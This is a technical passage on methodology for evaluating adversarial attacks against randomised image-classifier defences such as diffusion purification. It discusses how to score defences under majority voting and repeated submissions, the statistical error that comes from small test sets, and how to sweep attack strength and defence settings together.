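Kassis and colleagues doubt that the reweighting explains the improvement. They report that DiffHammer's code used different step sizes in the forward and backward passes, which corrupted the gradients. After they gave every attack the same corrected gradients, DiffHammer beat the ordinary attack on DiffPure by three images out of 256. On the guided purifier GDMP it did worse, leaving 25.4% accuracy where the ordinary attack left 16.8%. Both comparisons score the defence by a majority vote. An evaluator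 should therefore check the gradients and raise K first. Reweighting is still worth trying afterwards, because adding an attack to a per-image worst case can lower the measured accuracy but can't raise it.

### One image, three scores

Suppose the defended system classifies an attacked image correctly in 80% of independent draws. Whether that counts as robust depends on the deployment:

- If the system purifies the image once and the attacker has one try, the image scores 80% on average.
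- If the system purifies many copies and takes a majority vote, it is almost always right. Eleven copies give the correct label 98.8% of the time, and 51 copies more than 99.99%.
- If the attacker may submit the image ten times and needs one success, the attack works with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the system classifies attacked image i correctly on a fresh draw. The three scores for n images are then

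one draw: (1/n) · Σᵢ pᵢ

majority vote over many draws: (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ pᵢ > ½ ]

M submissions: (1/n) · Σᵢ pᵢᴹ

(A vote can also succeed with pᵢ below one half if the wrong answers are split among several labels.)

For repeated submissions, the evaluator has to raise each image's probability of correct classification to the power of the number of submissions, then average over the images. Two systems can both score about 50% with one draw per image but differ widely after ten submissions. If a system always gets half the images right and the other half wrong, its accuracy stays at 50%. If it has an independent 50% chance of getting each image right on each submission, its accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

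Wang and colleagues prove that robustness to M submissions cannot be estimated without bias from fewer than M draws per image, and that the usual estimate from so few draws tends to be too high. With at least M draws, the evaluator can compute the chance that M of them, picked at random, are all correct. If 40 of 50 draws are correct, that chance is 8.3% for ten submissions, compared with 10.7% from 0.8¹⁰.

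The score should therefore depend on how many attempts the deployed system allows. If a login system blocks a user after ten failures, a sensible test gives the attacker ten submissions. A spam filter may keep no record of earlier attempts, and Kassis and colleagues note that attackers can then retry as often as they like.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, use the term "nag factor" for the effect of retrying an attack, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They demonstrated it on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, even with 100 copies per vote. When the defence reused the same noise for every prediction, accuracy stayed the same however many attempts the attacker made.

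### Purifiers under repeated submission and voting

The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and all use the same type of classifier. The last column gives the share of images classified correctly on all ten draws.

| Defence | Attack | Measured by | One draw, average | Majority of ten | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | none | Wang and colleagues | 91.0% | – | 76.6% |
| DiffPure | PGD | Wang and colleagues | 52.7% | – | 31.1% |
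| DiffPure | DiffHammer | Wang and colleagues | 42.5% | – | 22.7% |
| DiffPure | BPDA | Kassis and colleagues | – | 72.3% | 32.8% |
| DiffPure | AutoAttack, exact gradient | Kassis and colleagues | – | 39.5% | 17.2% |
| GDMP | none | Wang and colleagues | 93.3% | – | 83.8% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | Wang and colleagues | 41.6% | – | 27.5% |
| GDMP | AutoAttack, exact gradient | Kassis and colleagues | – | 16.8% | 7.0% |

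An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can make a randomised defence misclassify it without adding a perturbation. DiffPure classifies 91.0% of unaltered images correctly on average, but only 76.6% correctly ten times in a row. An evaluator who reports robustness over ten submissions should therefore also report clean accuracy over ten submissions. Otherwise, mistakes that the defence makes on unaltered images will be attributed to the attack.

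The scoring rule can matter as much as the attack. Under BPDA, DiffPure scores 72.3% by majority vote and 32.8% over ten draws. A paper could report either figure as "robust accuracy under BPDA", but comparing it with another defence's figure under the other rule would not show which defence is more robust.

Kassis and colleagues propose voting over several purifications instead of purifying once. On ImageNet at 4/255, this raised DiffPure's score with one classifier from 12.1% to 29.7%. In *DensePure* (2022), which uses the same idea to prove lower bounds on robustness, more votes also raised certified accuracy. But voting multiplies the running time of an already slow defence. The gain is also partial, and another attack by Kassis and colleagues, which has no L-infinity budget, removes nearly all of it.

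The last column is also a harsher test than submitting one finished image ten times. Kassis and colleagues check ten draws at every attack step and stop at the first mistake, so an image can face up to 1,000 draws over 100 steps. Wang and colleagues' algorithm returns the lowest robustness it records at any step. In a separate experiment on a smaller classifier, Kassis and colleagues finished the attack before purifying each image 20 times. DiffPure classified 30.9% of the images correctly in all 20 draws. The classifier and attack settings also differ between the two experiments, but the fresh draws at every attack step probably explain part of the difference from 17.2%.

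### Scoring saved images with fresh draws

The measured accuracy of a randomised defence can fall below the true value, which cannot happen with a static model. Suppose the system classifies an image correctly in 99% of draws, and the perturbations have no effect. An attack that checks one fresh draw at each of 100 steps and stops at the first mistake will still report success 63% of the time. When it does, the evaluator scores the image as a failure, although the system would misclassify a single submission only 1% of the time.

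Du and colleagues avoid this in MEFA, their exact-gradient framework, by separating the attack from the scoring. The attack runs once and saves its final images. A second process, called validation, purifies each saved image H times and combines the classifier's outputs to approximate the system's prediction after infinitely many purifications. Their score is therefore closer to a majority vote than to a single submission.

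DiffPure's measured robust accuracy varied less between runs when more draws were used per image. The evaluation was repeated three times on the same 60 images. With one draw per image, robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. It ranged from 55.0% to 60.0% with 30 draws and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. The standard deviation fell from 5.4 points with one draw to 2.6 with 30 and 1.7 with 50.

Repeated purification can also move the average, in either direction. These are their results on 510 CIFAR-10 images:

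| Defence | Attack | 1 draw | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | none | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| DiffPure | BPDA, L-infinity 8/255 | 80.4% | 86.1% |
| DiffPure | exact gradient, L2 0.5 | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| DiffPure | exact gradient, L-infinity 8/255 | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Discrete diffusion purifier | exact gradient, L-infinity 8/255 | 41.6% | 35.5% |

Averaging many draws pushes each image towards its most common outcome. Under a weak attack, most images are classified correctly in most draws, so averaging raises the score. A strong attack makes most draws wrong for many images, and averaging then turns their occasional correct results into failures. Using 50 draws instead of one therefore widens the measured gap between a weak and a strong attack. For DiffPure, the gap between BPDA and the exact gradient grows from 37 points to 44.

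Separating the two processes also saves time when an evaluator changes the scoring rule. For an energy-based purifier, validating saved images took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation. The attack still has to run once, but other researchers can then re-score its images under their own deployment rule.

Du and colleagues applied the same validation to images from DiffAttack. Kang and colleagues had reported 46.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure under this attack, but Du and colleagues measured 55.5% with one fresh draw and 61.6% with 50. For a discrete purifier, the reported accuracy was 54.7%, and they measured 64.7% with one draw and 67.7% with 50.

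The original protocol had therefore probably understated the defence's robustness on these images. Du and colleagues attribute this to counting an attack as successful as soon as the defence fails on one random draw. On an example image, they found that the loss at that moment was much lower than it was later in the attack, so the failure was less likely to repeat. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Kang and colleagues used other test images, and Du and colleagues have an interest in showing that a competing attack is weak. Their own stronger attack also shows that DiffPure's true robustness is well below 61.6%. A fixed protocol can overstate one attack's strength while an even stronger attack remains undiscovered.

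The simplest safeguard is to score the finished images with random draws that were not used to choose them. If the attacker can watch the system's answers and stop at the first success, the evaluator should count those successes but also report how many queries the attacker made.

### The margin of error on a small test set

Attacks on purifiers take so long that most evaluators use a few hundred images. With n randomly chosen images and a robust accuracy of R, the 95% margin of error is about

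1.96 · √( R(1 − R) / n )

At R = 50%, this gives:

| Test images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 60 | ±12.7 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 256 | ±6.1 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

With 512 images, a measured 50% is therefore compatible with anything from about 46% to 54%, before considering whether a better attack exists.

Repeating the attack on the same images does not remove this error. If the evaluator scores each image with H draws, the variance of the average is

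(1/n) · [ variance of pᵢ between images + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / H ]

A larger H shrinks only the second term. In Du and colleagues' experiments, three 50-draw scores on the same 60 images were all between 55% and 58%, but the same defence scored 41.8% on 510 images. The smaller set may have been unusually easy, but chance would not normally produce a 15-point gap, so the attack settings may have differed too. The agreement between the three scores could not have revealed the problem, because they all came from the same images.

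For the same reason, evaluators should compare two defences on the same images. Suppose defence A gets 266 of 512 images right and defence B gets 246, a difference of 3.9 points. If each was tested on its own random set, the margin of error on the difference is about ±6.1 points, so the result could easily be chance. If both were tested on the same images, and A alone was right on 35 of them and B alone on 15, the images on which they agree don't affect the difference. The margin then shrinks to ±2.7 points, and A's lead is unlikely to be chance.

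This calculation needs the outcome for every image, which published averages do not give. It also does not correct for an attack that is weaker against one of the two defences.

### Does robustness from randomness count?

Researchers disagree about whether a defence deserves credit for accuracy that disappears once the attacker knows the noise.

Lucas and colleagues argue that defenders should avoid randomness where they can. In their tests, a version of DiffPure that used the same noise for every image kept 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88% for the original. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the original. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, and that a deterministic version is easier to evaluate.

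Later results suggest that 67% was far too high. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed the noise in both the noising and denoising stages and used the same noise for the attack and the test, so the attacker could optimise against the exact function that would classify the image.

| Dataset and budget | Attack | Fresh noise | Fresh noise, attack uses EOT | Fixed noise |
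|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | BPDA | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Liu and Wei regard the fixed-noise figure as the genuine robustness and the rest as gradient masking. They consider EOT a transfer attack, because it optimises against the average of many noisy systems but is then tested on one of them. They found an average correlation of only 0.17 between EOT's perturbations and those from PGD with access to the noise. Perturbations computed for two different noise draws had a correlation of 0.08.

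The 48-point drop on CIFAR-10 overstates the effect of randomness because the 71.9% comes from an attack without EOT. Stronger attacks with fresh noise have already reduced DiffPure's accuracy to the mid-forties. Compared with those attacks, knowing the noise lowers accuracy by roughly another 20 points, though the classifiers and attacks differ between these studies.

The opposing argument is that a real attacker cannot know the noise in advance. Let C(δ, ξ) be 1 if the system is correct for perturbation δ and noise ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

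average over ξ of [ min over δ of C(δ, ξ) ] ≤ min over δ of [ average over ξ of C(δ, ξ) ]

The left side is robustness with known noise, where the attacker may choose a different perturbation for every draw. The right side is robustness with fresh noise, where the attacker must use the same perturbation for all draws. For the defender who flips a coin between two models with different weaknesses, the left side is 0% and the right side is 50%. This protection is real, so it seems wrong to call all of it gradient masking.

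A low fixed-noise score alone cannot show whether such protection exists. Each draw may have its own weakness, or the draws may share one that EOT failed to find. Kassis and colleagues' voting results suggest that shared weaknesses are common. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy under a vote from 91.0% to 39.5%, so for about half of the images it found a single perturbation that fooled the vote, and randomness was protecting those images mainly from weaker attacks.

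Some developers still present randomness as a strength. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes random sampling as a robust solution and reports that its method beats MimicDiffusion, another purifier, by about nine points under PGD. That is weak evidence, because Kassis and colleagues reduced MimicDiffusion's robustness from a reported 92.7% to 25.8% under a majority vote, and to 2.7% when one mistake in 128 draws counted as a failure.

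An evaluator can report accuracy with known noise and with fresh noise side by side, since the importance of the difference depends on the deployment. It matters most for a system that accepts one submission and keeps its random draws unpredictable. If attackers can retry, the advantage of fresh noise shrinks quickly. A defence that classifies an adversarial image correctly on half of all draws has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of classifying it correctly on ten submissions in a row.

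## Varying attack strength and defence strength together

Evaluators can vary many settings, including the number of noise draws, but papers usually vary only the attack or only the defence. The resulting trend can be the opposite of the true one, because an attack that is adequate against a mild setting of a defence may be much too weak against a strong one.

### An invented grid

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a purifier at three strengths and PGD attacks of three lengths. The evaluator has adapted the attacks to each purifier strength separately.

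| Defence setting | Clean accuracy | Robust, 10 steps | Robust, 50 steps | Robust, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | 45% | 40% | 38% |
| Medium | 88% | 58% | 44% | 36% |
| High | 80% | 66% | 41% | 30% |

The high defence setting looks best by a wide margin with 10 attack steps, the medium setting looks best with 50, and the low setting looks best with 200. An evaluator who tested only one of these attack lengths would recommend a different setting depending on which one they chose, and would see nothing odd in their results.

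In a real purifier, heavy purification could make gradients noisier, so the attack would need more steps to make progress. It could also erase detail that the classifier relies on, which would leave the image closer to a wrong label. The noisy gradients would keep a short attack from exploiting that lost detail.

The defence strengths should be compared by the lowest figure in each row, which is 38% for low, 36% for medium and 30% for high. The row averages are 41%, 46% and 45.7%, which would put medium first, but averaging gives the 10-step attack a third of the weight, and an attacker has no reason to use it that often.

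The short attack also gives the false impression that a stronger defence trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. At 10 attack steps, raising defence strength from low to high appears to increase robust accuracy by 21 points and lowers clean accuracy by 12. At 200 steps, the same change lowers robust accuracy by 8 points and clean accuracy by 12.

The grid is also unfinished, because the attack has come close to levelling off only against the low setting. Between 50 and 200 steps, accuracy fell by 2 points at the low setting, 8 at medium and 11 at high. More steps would probably widen the low setting's lead. The evaluator should still run them on all three settings, because if accuracy at the low setting fell from 38% to 35%, it would be below the current figure for medium.

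### Running the sweep

1. List the settings on each side. For the defence, these might be the noise level, the number of views and the threshold of a gate, and they should include "off". For the attack, they are the steps, step size, restarts, draws per gradient and type of gradient.
2. Divide the images into a development set and a test set.
3. On the development images, recompute the attack for every defence setting, with gradients through the defence at that setting.
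4. For each defence setting, raise the attack's strength until robust accuracy falls by no more than repeat runs vary.
5. Take the lowest robust accuracy for each defence setting, image by image.
6. Plot it beside clean accuracy, with one point per defence setting.
7. Only now choose the defence setting.
8. Attack the chosen setting on the test images, with the strongest attack found, and report that result.

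The evaluator needs to fix the norm, the attacker's knowledge and the number of submissions in advance rather than vary them in the sweep, because these choices define the claim. The perturbation budget can be fixed or varied, and it has its own kind of plot, described below.

The per-image worst case for each defence setting should also include the perturbations computed against the other settings. This takes little computation, since the evaluator only has to run the saved images through the defence again, with new random draws if the defence is randomised.

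When varying defence strength, it is easy to forget to test with the defence turned off. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of two adversarially trained classifiers and varied the number of forward steps, which sets how much noise the purifier adds before it denoises. They used CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255.

| Classifier | No purification | 100 forward steps | 200 forward steps |
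|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with TRADES, a standard adversarial training method | 55.3% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Trained on additional generated images | 69.0% | 58.2% | 53.0% |

Only the first column shows that the better classifier loses 11 points when the purifier is switched on at all. A sweep that started at 100 steps would leave out that column, and its results would suggest using less noise.

Developers often tune a defence without setting aside separate images to test it. Lee and Kim say that these settings cannot in general be properly validated, since the diffusion models never see adversarial examples in training. They tried many settings to maximise robust accuracy and chose a purifier that runs eight rounds of noising and denoising, starting with the gentler ones. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.8%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure. However, they used the same 512 images in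 all their CIFAR-10 experiments on purifiers, so the images that helped them choose the schedule also produced its score. Luck in the selection would not normally produce a nine-point lead, but it may account for some of it. They could have attacked half of the images to choose the schedule and the other half to test it, although this would have widened the margin of error.

### Robust accuracy at every budget

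The robustness–perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. It starts at clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and falls as the attacker gains room. An evaluator can build it by attacking at one budget after another, or can use a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. If d(xᵢ) is the size of the smallest one found for image i, and zero if the model was already wrong, the curve is

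ρ(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ d(xᵢ) > ε ]

One run therefore gives an estimate for every budget. The estimate is an upper bound throughout, since a smaller successful perturbation may exist.

Suppose the smallest perturbations an attack finds that cause misclassification are 1, 3, 5, 9 and 12 brightness steps for five images on model A, and 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7 for the same images on model B. At a budget of 4 steps, accuracy is 60% for model A and 100% for model B. At a budget of 8, it is 40% for model A and 0% for model B. The area under each model's curve of accuracy against budget equals its average smallest perturbation, which is 6 for A and 6.4 for B. These areas are similar even though model A loses accuracy gradually and model B loses all of it between budgets of 4 and 8.

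In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) adapt APGD to this kind of search. Ordinary APGD keeps every perturbation within a fixed budget, but their version gives each image its own budget and adjusts it as the attack runs. If the current perturbation fools the model, the budget shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it grows. They combine this attack with several others and keep the smallest successful perturbation that any of them finds for each image, which extends the per-image worst case to all budgets at once.

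Scionis and colleagues tested 30 models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. When they ranked the CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack over a range of L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. Comparing models at a single budget can therefore be misleading. For example, at the standard L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity perturbations kept 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against three norms together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reversed, and the second model did slightly better over the whole curve.

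L-infinity rankings also changed with the budget, with all ten ImageNet models moving by at least two places. But Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose curves crossed above the standard L-infinity budget, so the usual leaderboard order is more dependable there than the L2 results might suggest.

An evaluation that uses a minimum-norm attack still needs a good attack at the budget of interest. Scionis and colleagues tested their ensemble on 13 models they had not used to design it. The largest version was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 at the standard L2 budget, but on only five at the standard L-infinity budget. The differences under L-infinity were small, with AutoAttack ahead by 0.2 points on average.

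All 30 models are static, and nearly all the evidence for these attacks comes from adversarially trained models. Scionis and colleagues say that their pool of gradient-based attacks does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable parts, as many test-time defences do. For a randomised defence, the size of the smallest successful perturbation is also not fixed until the evaluator specifies how often the perturbation must succeed.

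It is usually safer to run an attack fitted to the test-time defence at several fixed budgets and join the points into a curve. Scionis and colleagues drew AutoAttack's curves this way, with ten budgets per model. They set nine of the budgets at percentiles of the smallest perturbations their own attacks had found, so that the points fell where the curve was dropping. Any perturbation that works at one budget should also count as a success at every larger one, so that the curve never rises.

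A defence with adjustable strength has one curve per setting. The evaluator should plot these curves separately and compare defences by keeping each one at a single setting across all attack budgets. A curve made from the best result at each budget would match a deployed system only if that system knew the attacker's budget and changed its settings accordingly.

### How real purifiers respond

The invented grid reverses completely under a strong attack, but published sweeps of diffusion purifiers show a different pattern. Li and colleagues varied the number of forward steps in DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and recomputed the full-gradient attack for each number, at a budget of 8/255. The usual setting, a t∗ of 0.1, corresponds to 100 forward steps.

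| Forward steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 110 | 91.2% | 43.8% |
| 120 | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 89.8% | 47.9% |
| 140 | 89.5% | 48.4% |
| 150 | 87.9% | 49.0% |

Adding noise raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, so here the trade-off persists under a strong attack. Li and colleagues found that more attack steps and draws make no difference, but their evidence comes from DiffPure with 100 forward steps, not 150. The extra noise could make the attack converge more slowly, as in the invented grid. Doubling the attack's length at 150 forward steps would show whether this explains part of the gain.

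Lee and Kim covered a wider range, from 30 to 300 forward steps. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose up to about 200 steps and then fell. The two sweeps are consistent, since robust accuracy was still rising between 100 and 150 steps. An evaluator who had tested only step counts where robust accuracy was rising might have recommended adding ever more noise.

The reverse steps, in which the diffusion model removes the noise, are set separately. Their effect depends on the sampler, the rule that takes the image from one noise level to the next. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each reverse step, while DDIM adds none. Li and colleagues tested both samplers with 100 forward steps.

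| Reverse steps | DDPM, clean | DDPM, robust | DDIM, clean | DDIM, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 45.8% | 93.5% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 41.0% | 92.2% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 31.3% | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 29.1% | – | 91.8% | 41.0% |
| 1 | 17.6% | – | 91.8% | 41.4% |

With DDIM, robust accuracy stays within about a point from 1 reverse step to 100. Li and colleagues conclude that purifiers may gain nothing from extra reverse steps meant to complicate the attack, because an attacker with enough computation can neutralise the extra steps. Their DDIM results support this, but with DDPM, going from 100 steps to 5 lowers robust accuracy by 14.6 points. Most of that loss occurs because more images are misclassified with the shortened purifier even without an attack. Robust accuracy is 51% of clean accuracy at 100 steps and still 45% at 5 steps. This is a good reason to report clean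 accuracy in the same table.

Lee and Kim also found that more denoising steps improved robustness, and that DDPM benefited more than DDIM. In one sweep, they increased the number of steps in the purifier but always computed the attack's gradients from a five-step copy. The copy approximated the purifier less well as steps were added, so any gain in that sweep could have come from a weaker attack rather than a stronger defence. They therefore ran another sweep in which the attack and the purifier used the same number of steps, from 1 to 20, and robustness still rose.

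The effect of one defence setting can also depend on another. In Lee and Kim's tests, with the attacker using the same sampler as the defence, accuracy under attack at 100 forward steps was 44.8% with DDPM and 37.2% with DDIM. At 200 forward steps it was 50.4% and 51.3%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. A developer who chose DDPM for its advantage at 100 steps would lose that advantage by raising the noise to 200 steps. Where computation allows, a sweep should include a few combinations of defence settings instead of varying each one alone.

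The attack's strength also depends on the length of the surrogate, the shortened copy of the purifier that Lee and Kim used for gradients. Against DiffPure, robust accuracy was 46.8% with a 20-step copy, 50.1% with 10 steps and 62.9% with four. Against a deterministic 10-step version of the purifier, a four-step copy gave 36.4%, almost the same as the 36.0% from the exact gradient. Because a four-step copy can work well for one sampler but give a result 16 points above that of a 20-step copy for another, the surrogate's length needs to be checked for each defence setting.

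### Attacks made for another setting

An attack that uses fewer rounds of purification than the defence can be stronger than one that reproduces the defence exactly. Lee and Kim repeated the whole purification process, noising and denoising, for several rounds and varied the number of rounds separately in the defence and in the attack. On CIFAR-10, when the defence used one or two rounds, the attack with the matching number worked best. When the defence used three rounds, an attack through two was stronger, and when it used five, an attack through three was stronger. This is probably because gradients become noisier as they pass through more rounds, so at some point a cleaner gradient through fewer rounds is more useful than a noisy one through the full defence.

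Their ImageNet results, at 4/255, form about the smallest grid that can change a conclusion:

| Rounds in the defence | Clean accuracy | Robust, attack through one round | Robust, attack through two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 64.8% | 19.8% | 26.8% |
| Two | 59.1% | 27.9% | 25.0% |

The second round of purification appears to add 8 points of robustness if every attack goes through one round, but to remove almost 2 if every attack goes through two. By the lowest figure in each row, the second round adds about 5 points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by nearly 6. These attacks ran for only 20 steps, a tenth of the number used on CIFAR-10, so all four robust accuracy figures may be too high.

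Lee and Kim applied the same caution to their own eight-round purifier. They attacked it through six different shortened copies and reported the lowest result, 55.8%. The highest was 62.7%, so the choice of copy changed the bound by about seven points. The three strongest attacks were within about a point of each other, and the most elaborate of them was not the strongest. For every dataset, they then used the design that had given the lowest result. This saves time, but the best shortened copy for CIFAR-10 may not be the best one for ImageNet, where the purifier adds more noise in its last rounds.

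Matching the attack to the defence mattered more with a simpler defence. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) blurs an image slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it before a vision-language model describes it or answers a question about it. The method draws the operations and their strengths at random for each image. In one experiment, though, Chen, Ouyang and Wu varied only a cyclic shift, which moves all pixels a set distance and brings those that leave one edge back in at the other. They computed attacks for each shift and tested them against every shift. The attacks generally did more damage when the defence used the shift they were computed for than when it used a different one.

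An evaluator who computed the attack at one shift and reused it at the others would therefore overestimate robustness at those other shifts, because the attack doesn't match them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may protect a deployed system, and it can if the system picks its shift at random and the attacker gets only one try. They ran only one round of the attack for each shift, compared with up to five in their main experiments, so a longer attack might transfer better.

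The difference between the two defences makes sense. Shifting an image only moves its pixels, so an attacker can use the correct shift and still compute an exact gradient, whereas using the correct number of purification rounds gives a worse gradient.

Chen and colleagues' results also show that increasing a defence's setting does not always strengthen it. The image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into patches 14 pixels wide. Against attacks computed on the undefended model, shifts of a few pixels helped a great deal, but shifts of 14 or 28 pixels helped much less because they keep each pixel in the same position within a patch. A sweep at 0, 14 and 28 pixels would therefore make shifting look almost useless, while one at 3, 7 and 10 would make it look reliable. When a setting might line up with the model's structure, testing a few irregularly spaced values is a precaution that takes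 little extra work.

Most of the paper's other sweeps of defence strength also use attacks on the undefended model. Stronger smoothing generally improved scores under attack, but the attack stayed the same, so these results cover only one column of the grid of attack and defence strengths. The researchers did run an adaptive attack on the complete randomised defence, using a dataset of questions about text in photographs. This attack averaged each gradient over random draws of the defence's settings. It partly overcame the defence, and using more draws generally lowered accuracy further, although accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model.

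### Computation as defence strength

Some models can spend more computation on an input before answering, and that amount can serve as the defence setting. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in intermediate text before answering. Their grids show how often the attack succeeds at each combination of the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack, and the computation spent on reasoning.

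In many of these grids, the attack success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, even though the researchers had not trained the models against the attacks. They also report important exceptions. Where the trend holds, a stronger defence setting remains better as the attacker's resources grow, at least within the range tested, which is the opposite of what happens in the invented grid.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (October 2025) varied both the number of PGD steps and the inference compute, which brought the test closer to the attacks used on image classifiers. More compute helped mainly models that were already fairly robust. In Lee and Kim's tests, by contrast, purification harmed classifiers that adversarial training had already made robust. The effect of a defence setting can therefore depend on the underlying static model, so a sweep on one model is weak evidence about another.

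When computation is the defence setting, the evaluator should plot how much the model actually used, because a reasoning model may use more or less than requested and an attack can change the amount. Increasing the defence's computation also increases the attack's, because every attack step has to run the defended system. If the attacker has a fixed amount of computation, doubling the defence's computation halves the number of attack steps, and the defence may look stronger only because the attack stopped sooner. For a claim about robustness, the attack should run until further steps no longer improve it, however much computation that takes. An evaluator who wants to claim only that attacks require a lot of computation can fix the attacker's computation instead, but should say so.

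### What a sweep costs

Two 100-step attacks with 20 noise draws per gradient require 2 × 100 × 20 = 4,000 passes through the defended system for each image. For 512 images and nine defence settings, that is about 18 million passes, and each pass through a diffusion purifier may run a large network dozens of times. Lee and Kim estimate that a single experiment with 200 attack steps, 20 draws and 30 network calls per purification would take almost ten days on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, so nine such experiments would take about three months.

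A single 200-step PGD run can fill three columns of the grid with little extra computation if the evaluator also saves the images at steps 10 and 50. Scionis and colleagues recorded their attacks' progress at regular intervals, which gave them results for several amounts of computation. This works only if the attack's early steps don't depend on the planned total number of steps. It doesn't work for APGD, which uses that total to schedule its step-size checks.

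Shortening the defence can also save computation. Li and colleagues ran their sweep of forward steps with five DDIM reverse steps instead of 100, which cut the computation for each attack step to about a twentieth. They had already found that the number of reverse steps made little difference with DDIM. With DDPM, the same shortcut would have meant testing a purifier that misclassifies almost a third of clean images.

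A weaker attack with 20 steps and 10 draws reduces the total for the two attacks from 4,000 passes per image to 400. But short attacks are not a safe way to choose which settings to test with longer ones. In the invented grid, keeping only the two best settings after 10 steps would discard the low setting, which turns out to be the most robust.

A safer rule is to drop a setting only if some attack has already reduced its robust accuracy below that of another setting under the full attack. More effort against the weaker setting can only lower its figure. Scionis and colleagues recommend this for comparing whole models. In their example, a candidate's curve under the short version of their ensemble was below an established model's curve under the full version at every budget, so they rejected the candidate after a third of the planned computation. They say no additional query could reverse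 that result, which is slightly too strong, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it. That is unlikely to matter here, where the gap is about 31 points at 8/255, but it could matter for a gap of two or three points.

To use the rule, the evaluator needs one fully attacked setting as a reference. A setting with high clean accuracy is a sensible choice, because a rival with lower clean accuracy then has to be more robust to be worth considering. Here is a possible plan for nine defence settings, say three noise levels combined with three numbers of rounds, assuming that two rivals survive the short attack:

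| Stage | Defence settings | Images | Passes per image | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack on every setting | 9 | 64 | 400 | 0.23 million |
| Full attack on the reference and two surviving rivals | 3 | 256 | 4,000 | 3.07 million |
| Full attack on the chosen setting, test images | 1 | 512 | 4,000 | 2.05 million |

The total is about 5.4 million passes, compared with 11.3 million for running the full attack on all nine settings and then on the test images. The 64 screening images should be among the 256 used later, so that the evaluator compares every setting with the reference on the same images. A sample of 64 can reveal only large differences, so the evaluator should keep any setting that falls just below the reference.

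If even less compute is available, the evaluator should keep the cells with the strongest attack. Testing three defence settings under a 200-step attack is more useful for choosing a setting than testing one setting under three attack lengths. Saving the images halfway through each run shows whether the attack was still improving. Other perturbation budgets can wait until two settings are left, since the choice would then change if their curves crossed. Cells that the evaluator never ran should stay blank in the published grid, and cells with only the short attack should be labelled, because a reader might otherwise mistake a high figure there for robustness.

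## Checking whether the defence held or the attack failed

When the longest attack in a sweep stops lowering accuracy, the remaining accuracy may reflect real robustness or a stuck attack. Attacks often get stuck because of gradient masking, where gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial examples exist. Measured accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the evaluator needs further tests.

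### Results that a working attack should not produce

An attack with more room to perturb the input, or more information about the model, must be at least as strong as an attack with less. If it succeeds less often, something is wrong with the attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist in 2019.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a failed attack |
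|---|---|
| Accuracy stays level or rises as the budget grows | A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| A one-step attack beats an iterated one | The iterated attack has more chances to improve, so it is probably stuck |
| A transfer or query-based attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all the information the other attacker has |
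| Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing |

Two specific budgets make the unlimited-budget test more exact. With an L-infinity budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so a classifier can get at most 10% right on a test set with ten equally common classes. With a budget of the full range, the attacker can submit any picture, and accuracy should reach zero. An attack that doesn't lower accuracy to these levels can't be trusted at 8/255, even though no real attacker would use such large budgets.

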